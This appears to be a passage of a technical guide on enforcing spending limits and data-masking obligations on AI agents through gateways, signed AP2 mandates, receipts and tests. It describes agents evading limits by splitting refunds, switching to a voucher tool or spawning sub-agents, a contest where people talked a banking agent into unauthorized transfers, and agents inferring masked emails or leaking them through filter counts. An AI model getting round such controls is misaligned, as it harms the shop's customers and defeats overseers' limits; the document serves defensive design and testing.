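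Each reservation should also record which day it belongs to, because it may be released after midnight. Suppose the decision point reserves 180 euros at 23:59 and releases them at 00:01. If it adds them to the new day's budget, the shop starts the day with 1,180 euros.

Some costs are unknown in advance, such as the price of a long answer from a language model. The decision point can reserve the most that the call could cost, say 20 cents, and return the unused 13 cents if the call costs 7. AADP budgets can use any countable unit, so the same method works for tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for).

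### How agents get around limits by accident

An agent can defeat the purpose of a limit without trying to deceive anyone, because a refusal may lead it to look for another way to finish its task.

**Splitting a payment.** Under the 200-euro rule, a refund of 250 euros needs a manager's approval, but two refunds of 125 euros do not. Sometimes the split is innocent, as when a customer returns two items from one order on different days. The decision point can handle both innocent and evasive splits by adding up all refunds on the order. The first 125 euros pass, but the second refund brings the total to 250, so it goes to the manager. The decision point must then keep a running total for each order, which it did not need when it checked each refund separately.

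**Using another tool.** The shop may also have a `send_voucher` tool. If the budget applies only to `issue_refund`, an agent that cannot refund 180 euros can send the customer a 180-euro voucher instead. Saha offers a good solution by letting tools with different names share one budget. The shop would label both tools "gives customers money" and attach the budget to that label. A general tool that can send any web request is harder to label, because it could contact the payment provider directly. The shop should keep the provider's password only in the gateway, so that no other tool can make payments.

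**Delegating to sub-agents.** Suppose an agent with a 1,000-euro limit starts three sub-agents and passes its limit on to each. None of them has more authority than the first agent, but together they can spend 3,000. Several designs forbid a sub-agent's authority from exceeding that of the agent that created it. For example, the delegation chains described by Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, cannot widen spending authority. That rule is useful, but it does not by itself limit the sum. The condition the shop needs is

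b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ 1,000

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the amounts the three sub-agents may spend. It could give them 400, 300 and 300 euros, but then one may run out while another has money left. It is better for all three to draw on the original agent's budget, which requires each call to identify that agent. In Mandato, the signed-permission design covered earlier, a sub-agent's permission must also be as narrow as its parent's or narrower. Racioppi lists how spending quotas should work with delegation as an open question.

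### Limits in a signed mandate

The shop's budget exists only at its own decision point. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead puts limits in a signed document that the agent shows to whoever handles the payment. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which is still the version in the published documentation, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The FIDO Alliance is using AP2 as a starting point for its own specifications, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa.

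Suppose the shop has a second agent that buys spare parts. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without a person present works roughly like this:

1. A manager signs an "open" mandate, which sets conditions such as one supplier, at most 200 dollars and an expiry time. The mandate also names the agent's cryptographic key.
2. The agent finds a part for 199 dollars and signs a "closed" mandate for this exact purchase.
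3. The credential provider, which holds the payment details (a digital wallet, for example), checks both mandates and issues a payment token.
4. The supplier checks a matching pair of mandates for the goods, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
5. The agent receives signed receipts.

The companies that check the mandates must use ordinary, predictable code for the checks, even if they use language models elsewhere. An attacker who took over the agent could not make it pay another supplier or spend $5,000 on one order, because outside companies would refuse the payment. They must also refuse any condition that their software does not recognize, the same strict rule that Saha applies to unknown obligations. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the resulting error can prompt a request for a person to approve the purchase directly.

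#### Who counts the payments

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines `payment.amount_range`, which limits each payment, and `payment.budget`, which limits the total when the agent may use a mandate repeatedly. A third condition, `payment.agent_recurrence`, sets how often the agent may use the mandate, for example monthly and at most 12 times. The company checking a mandate can apply the first limit to each payment separately, but it needs a record of earlier payments to apply the other two, because the signed mandate does not change after a purchase.

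AP2 requires that company to add each amount to the running total after approval, and does not describe reserving the amount beforehand. If the company checks two payments before adding either, both can pass even if together they exceed the limit, as with the two refunds of 180 euros. The company can avoid this by checking and adding each payment in one step, but the specification does not require it.

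AP2's main protection is a duty on the buying side. The agent may not use the same open mandate for another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. After a successful purchase, it must reduce what the open mandate still allows, often to nothing. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists as a threat a manipulated agent that approves several purchases under one mandate. The duty is weak protection against such an agent, and credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. That code would be an enforcement point on the buyer's side, and it would need its own reliable count.

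A mandate may also contain a budget that nobody enforces. Farigate's documentation for its product that checks AP2 mandates, *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify an…*, says the product records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence, while enforcement is planned but not yet available. A buyer who saw a 1,000-dollar budget in those records could easily assume the product had enforced it.

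Units are another source of error. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so 20000 means 200 dollars. Its example of a budget is `1000.00`, with no mention of cents. Software would stop the agent after 10 dollars if it read that budget as cents, and would allow a payment a hundred times too large if it read the payment maximum as dollars. Anyone who implements both conditions should test them with a real amount just above each limit.

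#### What each kind of limit can stop

| Problem | Limit at the shop's decision point | Limit in a signed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| One payment above the maximum | Stops it | Stops it |
| Two payments at once that exceed the total | Stops the second with a reservation | Stops the second only if the company checking it counts in one step |
| Many small payments | Stops them if they share a budget | Stops them only if the mandate has a total and somebody counts |
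| A payment that bypasses the gateway | Cannot stop it | Stops it if the recipient's side insists on a mandate |
| A limit the shop lowers at noon | Applies to the next decision | The old limit may apply until the mandate expires |
| Sub-agents that spend the same money | Stops them if they share a budget | AP2 does not yet cover delegation between agents |
| A useless purchase within every limit | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |

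Signed limits and usage counters work well together. Mandato puts the quota in a signed document and keeps the counter at the decision point. *DAAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft for authorizing agents, similarly puts a spending limit in a token and has the system make each debit in a single step.

For the spare-parts agent, the shop should keep the running total at its own decision point and give the agent a new mandate for each purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and the open mandate in its sample data lasts one hour. If the mandate allows one purchase of up to 200 dollars, an honest agent can spend no more than that. If a manipulated agent reused the mandate and nobody outside the shop kept count, it could spend 200 dollars repeatedly until the hour ended. The code that controls the agent's key should therefore refuse to sign a second purchase, even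 if the agent requests one.

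## Testing whether obligations were carried out

The decision log shows only what the decision point required, so the shop needs later evidence to know whether the gateway carried out its obligations. Some of this evidence should come from outside the gateway, because a faulty handler can wrongly report success.

### Three kinds of evidence

#### The gateway's own report

A discharge record links a decision to evidence that the gateway carried out one of its obligations. For the refund's `mask` obligation, it could look like this:

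```json
{
  "decision_id": "dec-7041",
  "obligation": "mask/1",
  "status": "discharged",
  "evidence": {"field": "result.card_number", "digits_visible": 4},
  "gateway": "gw-17",
  "completed_at": "2026-09-01T10:15:04Z"
}
```

Saha recommends including such evidence in the gateway's report on the action, so that the decision point stores it with the decision. These records are easy to produce, cover every call and quickly reveal a gateway that has no masking handler.

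This record shows only that the handler reached the line that writes it. The record would look the same if the gateway masked one copy of the receipt and gave the agent an unmasked copy.

#### A signed receipt

How much a signed receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's runtime, the software that executes tool calls for the model, signs a receipt for each call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a refund that never happened, though the company that runs the agent still could.

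In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) gives the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call. The service signs a record of what it observed, encrypts this receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, and creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the design yet.

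A receipt signed by the payment provider would be strong evidence that 180 euros was sent. But the provider cannot see whether the gateway reserved the money beforehand or masked the card number afterwards, so the receipt is not evidence that either obligation was carried out.

A set of valid receipts may also be incomplete. If a log returns ten receipts out of twenty, each of the ten still passes every check. Figuera lists three possible reasons for the missing receipts: the log's operator left them out, the search index does not cover them, or the owner searched the wrong log.

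In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a guardrail (a filter that checks an agent's responses) in an isolated hardware environment that signs a hash of the exact code it runs. They then altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's response in 100. Verification detected every change.

However, one of the guardrails they used found only 54% of the unsafe content in a separate accuracy test. For the 46% it missed, the proof that it ran would have been equally valid. A hardware signature could likewise show an outside auditor that the shop's masking code ran, but not that the code recognized the card number. The isolated setup was also about a third slower and needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much per hour.

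*An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) requires a receipt for a completed action to refer to the decision that authorized it. An enforcement point in "observe" mode, which records decisions without applying them, must not report that it enforced anything. Schrock warns that a receipt does not show that the policy was correct or that nobody could bypass the gateway.

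#### An independent observation

The most direct way to test masking is to plant a card number. The shop creates a test customer with a card number that appears nowhere else, has the agent read the customer's record, and then searches for the number everywhere it could have gone. If the search finds the number, the masking failed, whatever the discharge record contains.

The shop should search for the number in the agent's final answer and in the text the model received, messages to sub-agents, tool arguments, case notes, logs and outgoing emails. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of systems with several cooperating agents, 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%) leaked sensitive data through internal channels even though the final answer contained none. The search should also cover the number written with spaces and hyphens, in common encodings and in part. If the search finds nothing, the number may still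 be present in places or forms the shop did not search.

Each of the refund's obligations can have all three kinds of evidence:

| Obligation | Gateway's own report | Signed receipt | Independent observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `log` | Number of the log entry | The log service signs what it stored | Read the entry back with separate credentials |
| `mask` | Field and visible digits | Hardware signs that the masking code ran | Search for a planted card number |
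| `reserve` | Number of the reservation | The budget service signs the new total | Compare the budget with the provider's payments |
| `retain` | Location in the archive | The archive signs a hash of the file | Fetch the file in month eleven |

### Five tests for a gateway

The shop can run these tests on a copy of its system connected to the payment provider's test mode. Testers should check the results at the provider and in the databases instead of trusting the gateway's messages.

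Testers should first check that each test can fail. With masking switched off, a search for a planted number should find it. If it doesn't, the search is broken. Deng and colleagues similarly excluded two of their 67 automated workflows because approving the action did not trigger it, and a workflow that never acts would pass any test of refusals.

#### Send an unknown obligation

The test decision point allows a 180-euro refund and attaches an obligation of an unknown type, `x-test.unknown/1`. The provider should receive no payment, and the gateway should report `not_attempted` with the name of the type. The testers then try a known obligation type with an unsupported version, and a verdict unknown to the gateway. They should make each call twice in case the gateway caches decisions, and repeat the tests on every gateway, including the standby.

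#### Break each handler

The usual rule, which *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) states formally, is that a failed mandatory obligation blocks the permit. That works for obligations that come before the action. For later ones, the testers need to write down the right result in advance:

| Broken handler | Expected result |
|---|---|
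| `log`, first entry | No payment |
| `reserve` | No payment |
| `mask` on a customer record | The agent gets an error and no record |
| `mask` on a refund receipt | The payment stands, and the agent learns that it went through but gets no receipt |
| `retain` | The payment stands, the gateway keeps the masked receipt, and a person gets an alert |

Testers can break a handler by stopping it, delaying it past its time limit or making it return nonsense. They should also replace it with one that does nothing and reports success. The gateway cannot detect this last fault, so the refund will go through with a normal discharge record. The system passes this test if the search for the planted number raises an alarm.

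Programmers check their tests by deliberately adding faults, called mutations, to the software being tested. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to software that enforces policies on agents. The tests caught all 23 mutations that changed the software's behavior.

#### Cut off the decision point

The gateway should refuse the refund if it cannot reach the decision point. It should also refuse if the answer arrives too late, lacks a required field or belongs to a different action, all of which Schrock lists as reasons to withhold an action.

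The testers should also cut the gateway's connection to the decision point after the gateway has received its permit. The gateway may still pay, but it must keep its report and deliver it once it can reach the decision point again. If the gateway delivers the report twice, Saha requires the decision point to reject the second copy.

#### Replay an approval

Each approval should lead to exactly one payment. To test this, a manager approves a refund of 250 euros, and after the gateway pays, the testers submit the same approval again. They then restart all the software and submit it once more. Finally, they submit a new approval through two gateways at the same time.

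A system that keeps its list of used approvals only in memory may reject a reused approval at first but accept it after a restart. Schrock considers such a list insufficient for production and recommends a durable record that prevents two simultaneous requests from using the same approval.

This test is especially important for an organization that builds its own AADP gateway. In August, Saha's onedoor could resume an approved action from the decision point's side but did not accept an approval reference from a gateway. Saha notes that no implementation had yet used the gateway route.

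#### Run two spends at once

The testers set the remaining budget to 300 euros and release two refunds of 180 euros at the same time through different gateways. Only one should go out, leaving 120 euros.

A single pass proves little, because a race condition depends on timing. If the fault appears in 5% of pairs, one pair will probably miss it. With 60 pairs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

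1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

### How many tests are enough

The same arithmetic applies to any fault that affects calls at random. If masking fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. The shop needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

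| Random tests, all passed | Failure rate still possible | Unmasked records a day at that rate, with 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Deng and colleagues reported no refused action in 100 cases for each model and gave an upper limit of 3.7%. Their figure is a little higher than the 3% in the table because they used a two-sided interval.

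The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the shop draws them at random from its real calls. The shop learns little more from reading the same test record 300 times than from reading it once.

Random testing is also a slow way to find a fault that always occurs in one place. If one gateway has no masking handler, a single test at that gateway will reveal the fault, but 300 tests at other gateways will not.

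### Reconciling 10,000 decisions

Reconciliation uses real calls instead of test cases. Suppose that on Monday the decision point allowed 10,000 `get_customer` calls with a masking obligation, and the shop has discharge records for 9,940 of them. Staff should match the two sets by identifier, since a bare count would let a duplicate record hide a missing one:

```sql
SELECT i.decision_id, i.gateway
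FROM issued_obligations i
LEFT JOIN discharge_records d
  ON d.decision_id = i.decision_id
 AND d.obligation = i.obligation
 AND d.status = 'discharged'
WHERE i.obligation = 'mask/1' AND d.decision_id IS NULL;
```

The query returns 60 decisions. A missing record does not necessarily mean an exposed card number, so staff compare each case with the gateway's reports and with the agent's saved session, which contains the text the model received. They might find this:

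| What happened | How staff can tell | Calls | Did the agent receive a full number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway refused the call or withheld the record | Its report contains the error | 22 | No |
| The tool failed, so there was nothing to mask | The tool's server logged an error | 9 | No |
| The gateway masked the number, but the discharge record is late or lost | The saved session has only four digits | 18 | No |
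| The gateway returned the record without masking it | The saved session has the full number | 8 | Yes |
| Unknown | The session is missing | 3 | Possibly |

Records can be lost for ordinary reasons. Saha's onedoor can write results in batches to save time, but batches larger than about 16 results made it no faster. A crash could lose a whole batch even though the gateway had done all the work.

Staff should first investigate the eight unmasked records, looking for what they have in common, such as one gateway or a cached decision. Of the 10,000 calls, 9,969 returned a record, so the known failure rate is between 8/9,969 and 11/9,969, or 0.08% to 0.11%. The raw gap of 0.6% is more than five times as large.

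The 9,940 calls with discharge records need checking too, because some of those records may be wrong. If staff inspect 300 random saved sessions and find no full card number, the failure rate could still be 1%, or about 99 calls, which is more than the 60 missing records. A program that searches every session for card numbers would be better, and staff could then concentrate on what it finds.

Staff will miss calls that are absent from both lists unless they also check the customer database's own list of queries. For example, *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that returns its decision first and then takes about 9 milliseconds to write the audit entry. A crash before the entry is written could leave a permitted call without one.

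### Experiments on blocking

Most published experiments with such controls count how many forbidden actions the software blocked. These counts are little evidence of whether obligations were carried out, because a gateway can enforce every denial without carrying out any of the obligations attached to a permit.

Uchibeke ran a public contest with a $5,000 prize in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy. The enforcement point blocked transfers even when participants had persuaded the model to request them.

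The strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the agent could not have made a legitimate transfer either. Participants also chose which level to attack, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. The software's reference version did not yet implement escalation, so the contest did not test human review.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* compares a prompt with rules written in the Agent Control Specification (ACS). The test agent handled customer support for a bank and had to verify authorization before reading or changing sensitive records. An authorization check covered deposit accounts, but developers later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records without connecting them to the check.

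On 72 fixed prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases without a new control, 6% with a defensive prompt and 0% with one ACS rule covering all the services. If the 0% result is based on all 72 prompts, the true rate could still be about 4%.

Microsoft then tested the agent on 120 new cases in which people pressured it by claiming authority they had not proved. No typed field separated these requests from legitimate ones, so ACS used a classifier, a model that sorts requests. The classifier and a stricter prompt each reduced violations to 0%. But with the stricter prompt, the agent mishandled legitimate requests in 47% of cases. The rate was 27% with the classifier, the same as with neither measure.

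All the cases were synthetic, and Microsoft was testing its own specification. The method is still useful for testing obligations because it recorded the order of the tool calls, and a correct final answer cannot show whether the agent verified authorization before or after it read the data.

Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded tool calls without a language model. Their 225 runs covered every combination of five sets of tasks, five policy levels and three levels of technical faults, with three repetitions of each. The software changed 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. The strictest policy blocked 68.1% of the unsafe calls, while policies without limits on arguments or budgets blocked none.

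The researchers also planted secrets in the tools' output. The detector's recall was 0.875 at every policy level, including the one with no enforcement, because the researchers used the same detector throughout. The figure therefore measures how well the detector recognized secrets, not whether any software redacted them.

### Experiments on the effects of obligations

Only two of the experiments described here measured effects close to those of an obligation. Deng and colleagues checked whether an action happened after a person had approved or refused it. In four of their 59 comparable workflows (6.8%, 95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%), the action happened after a refusal. Millstone and colleagues checked whether protected data reached the model.

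Neither study tested whether a log entry survived a crash, whether a budget held under simultaneous spending, or whether software deleted data on time. Saha's onedoor has tests for releasing unused reservations, but these are a developer's tests of one program.

#### Masking outside the model

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda Data, gave four language models 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. They ran 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, every agent's prompt contained six rules for handling data. In half of these trials, an enforcement layer between the agent and its tools could also refuse calls, remove records and fields, and mask values.

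The main measure was "trace failure", which meant that protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Result | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
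| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested job finished | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work finished without a leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt mainly changed what the agents wrote. With its six rules, the share of final answers containing an exact protected value fell from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the prompt worked well.

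Part of the drop in finished jobs was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy refused or held for approval. On the 54 tasks where the layer altered the data or the request, agents finished 71.7% of jobs. Another language model judged whether a job was finished, so these figures are less certain than those for trace failures.

Many tasks were variants of the same scenario. When the researchers gave each group of related tasks equal weight, enforcement reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9). A fault in the simulated systems' search function affected 116 trials, but excluding those trials changed the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points.

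With one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added the protections one after another:

| Protection | Trials without a trace failure |
|---|---|
| Control over calls and records | 46.7% |
| Removal of sensitive fields added | 69.4% |
| Masking of whole fields and a guard on changes added | 88.6% |
| Masking of patterns in free text added | 100% |

This is the most direct evidence here that redaction works when software carries it out. Controlling only calls and access to records left more than half of the trials unprotected, because a record the agent was allowed to read could still contain a secret.

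The researchers also tried using a second language model to review the agent's messages. Trace failures occurred in 58.6% of those trials, compared with none under full enforcement with the same agent model. The reviewer saw each message only after the tools had run, when the data had already reached the agent model or the change had already been made. It also needed 930 extra model calls.

#### Values the agents worked out

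In four of the 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the final answer contained a protected email address that had never entered the model's context. The agents had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. The masking had succeeded, so a discharge record for it would have been correct. The shop should therefore plant both a random card number, to detect failed masking, and a realistic email address, to test whether an agent can guess what the gateway hides.

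In another trial, the agent searched on a masked email field and reported how many records matched. It found two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". No protected value appeared in any text, so the automatic check recorded no failure, and a search for planted data would also have missed the leak. To test for this, the shop can ask its agent to find a masked value by filtering. Banning all filters over masked fields would go too far. Millstone and colleagues point out that legitimate policies also use such fields to select records, so the gateway has to distinguish filters set by a policy from those the agent chooses.
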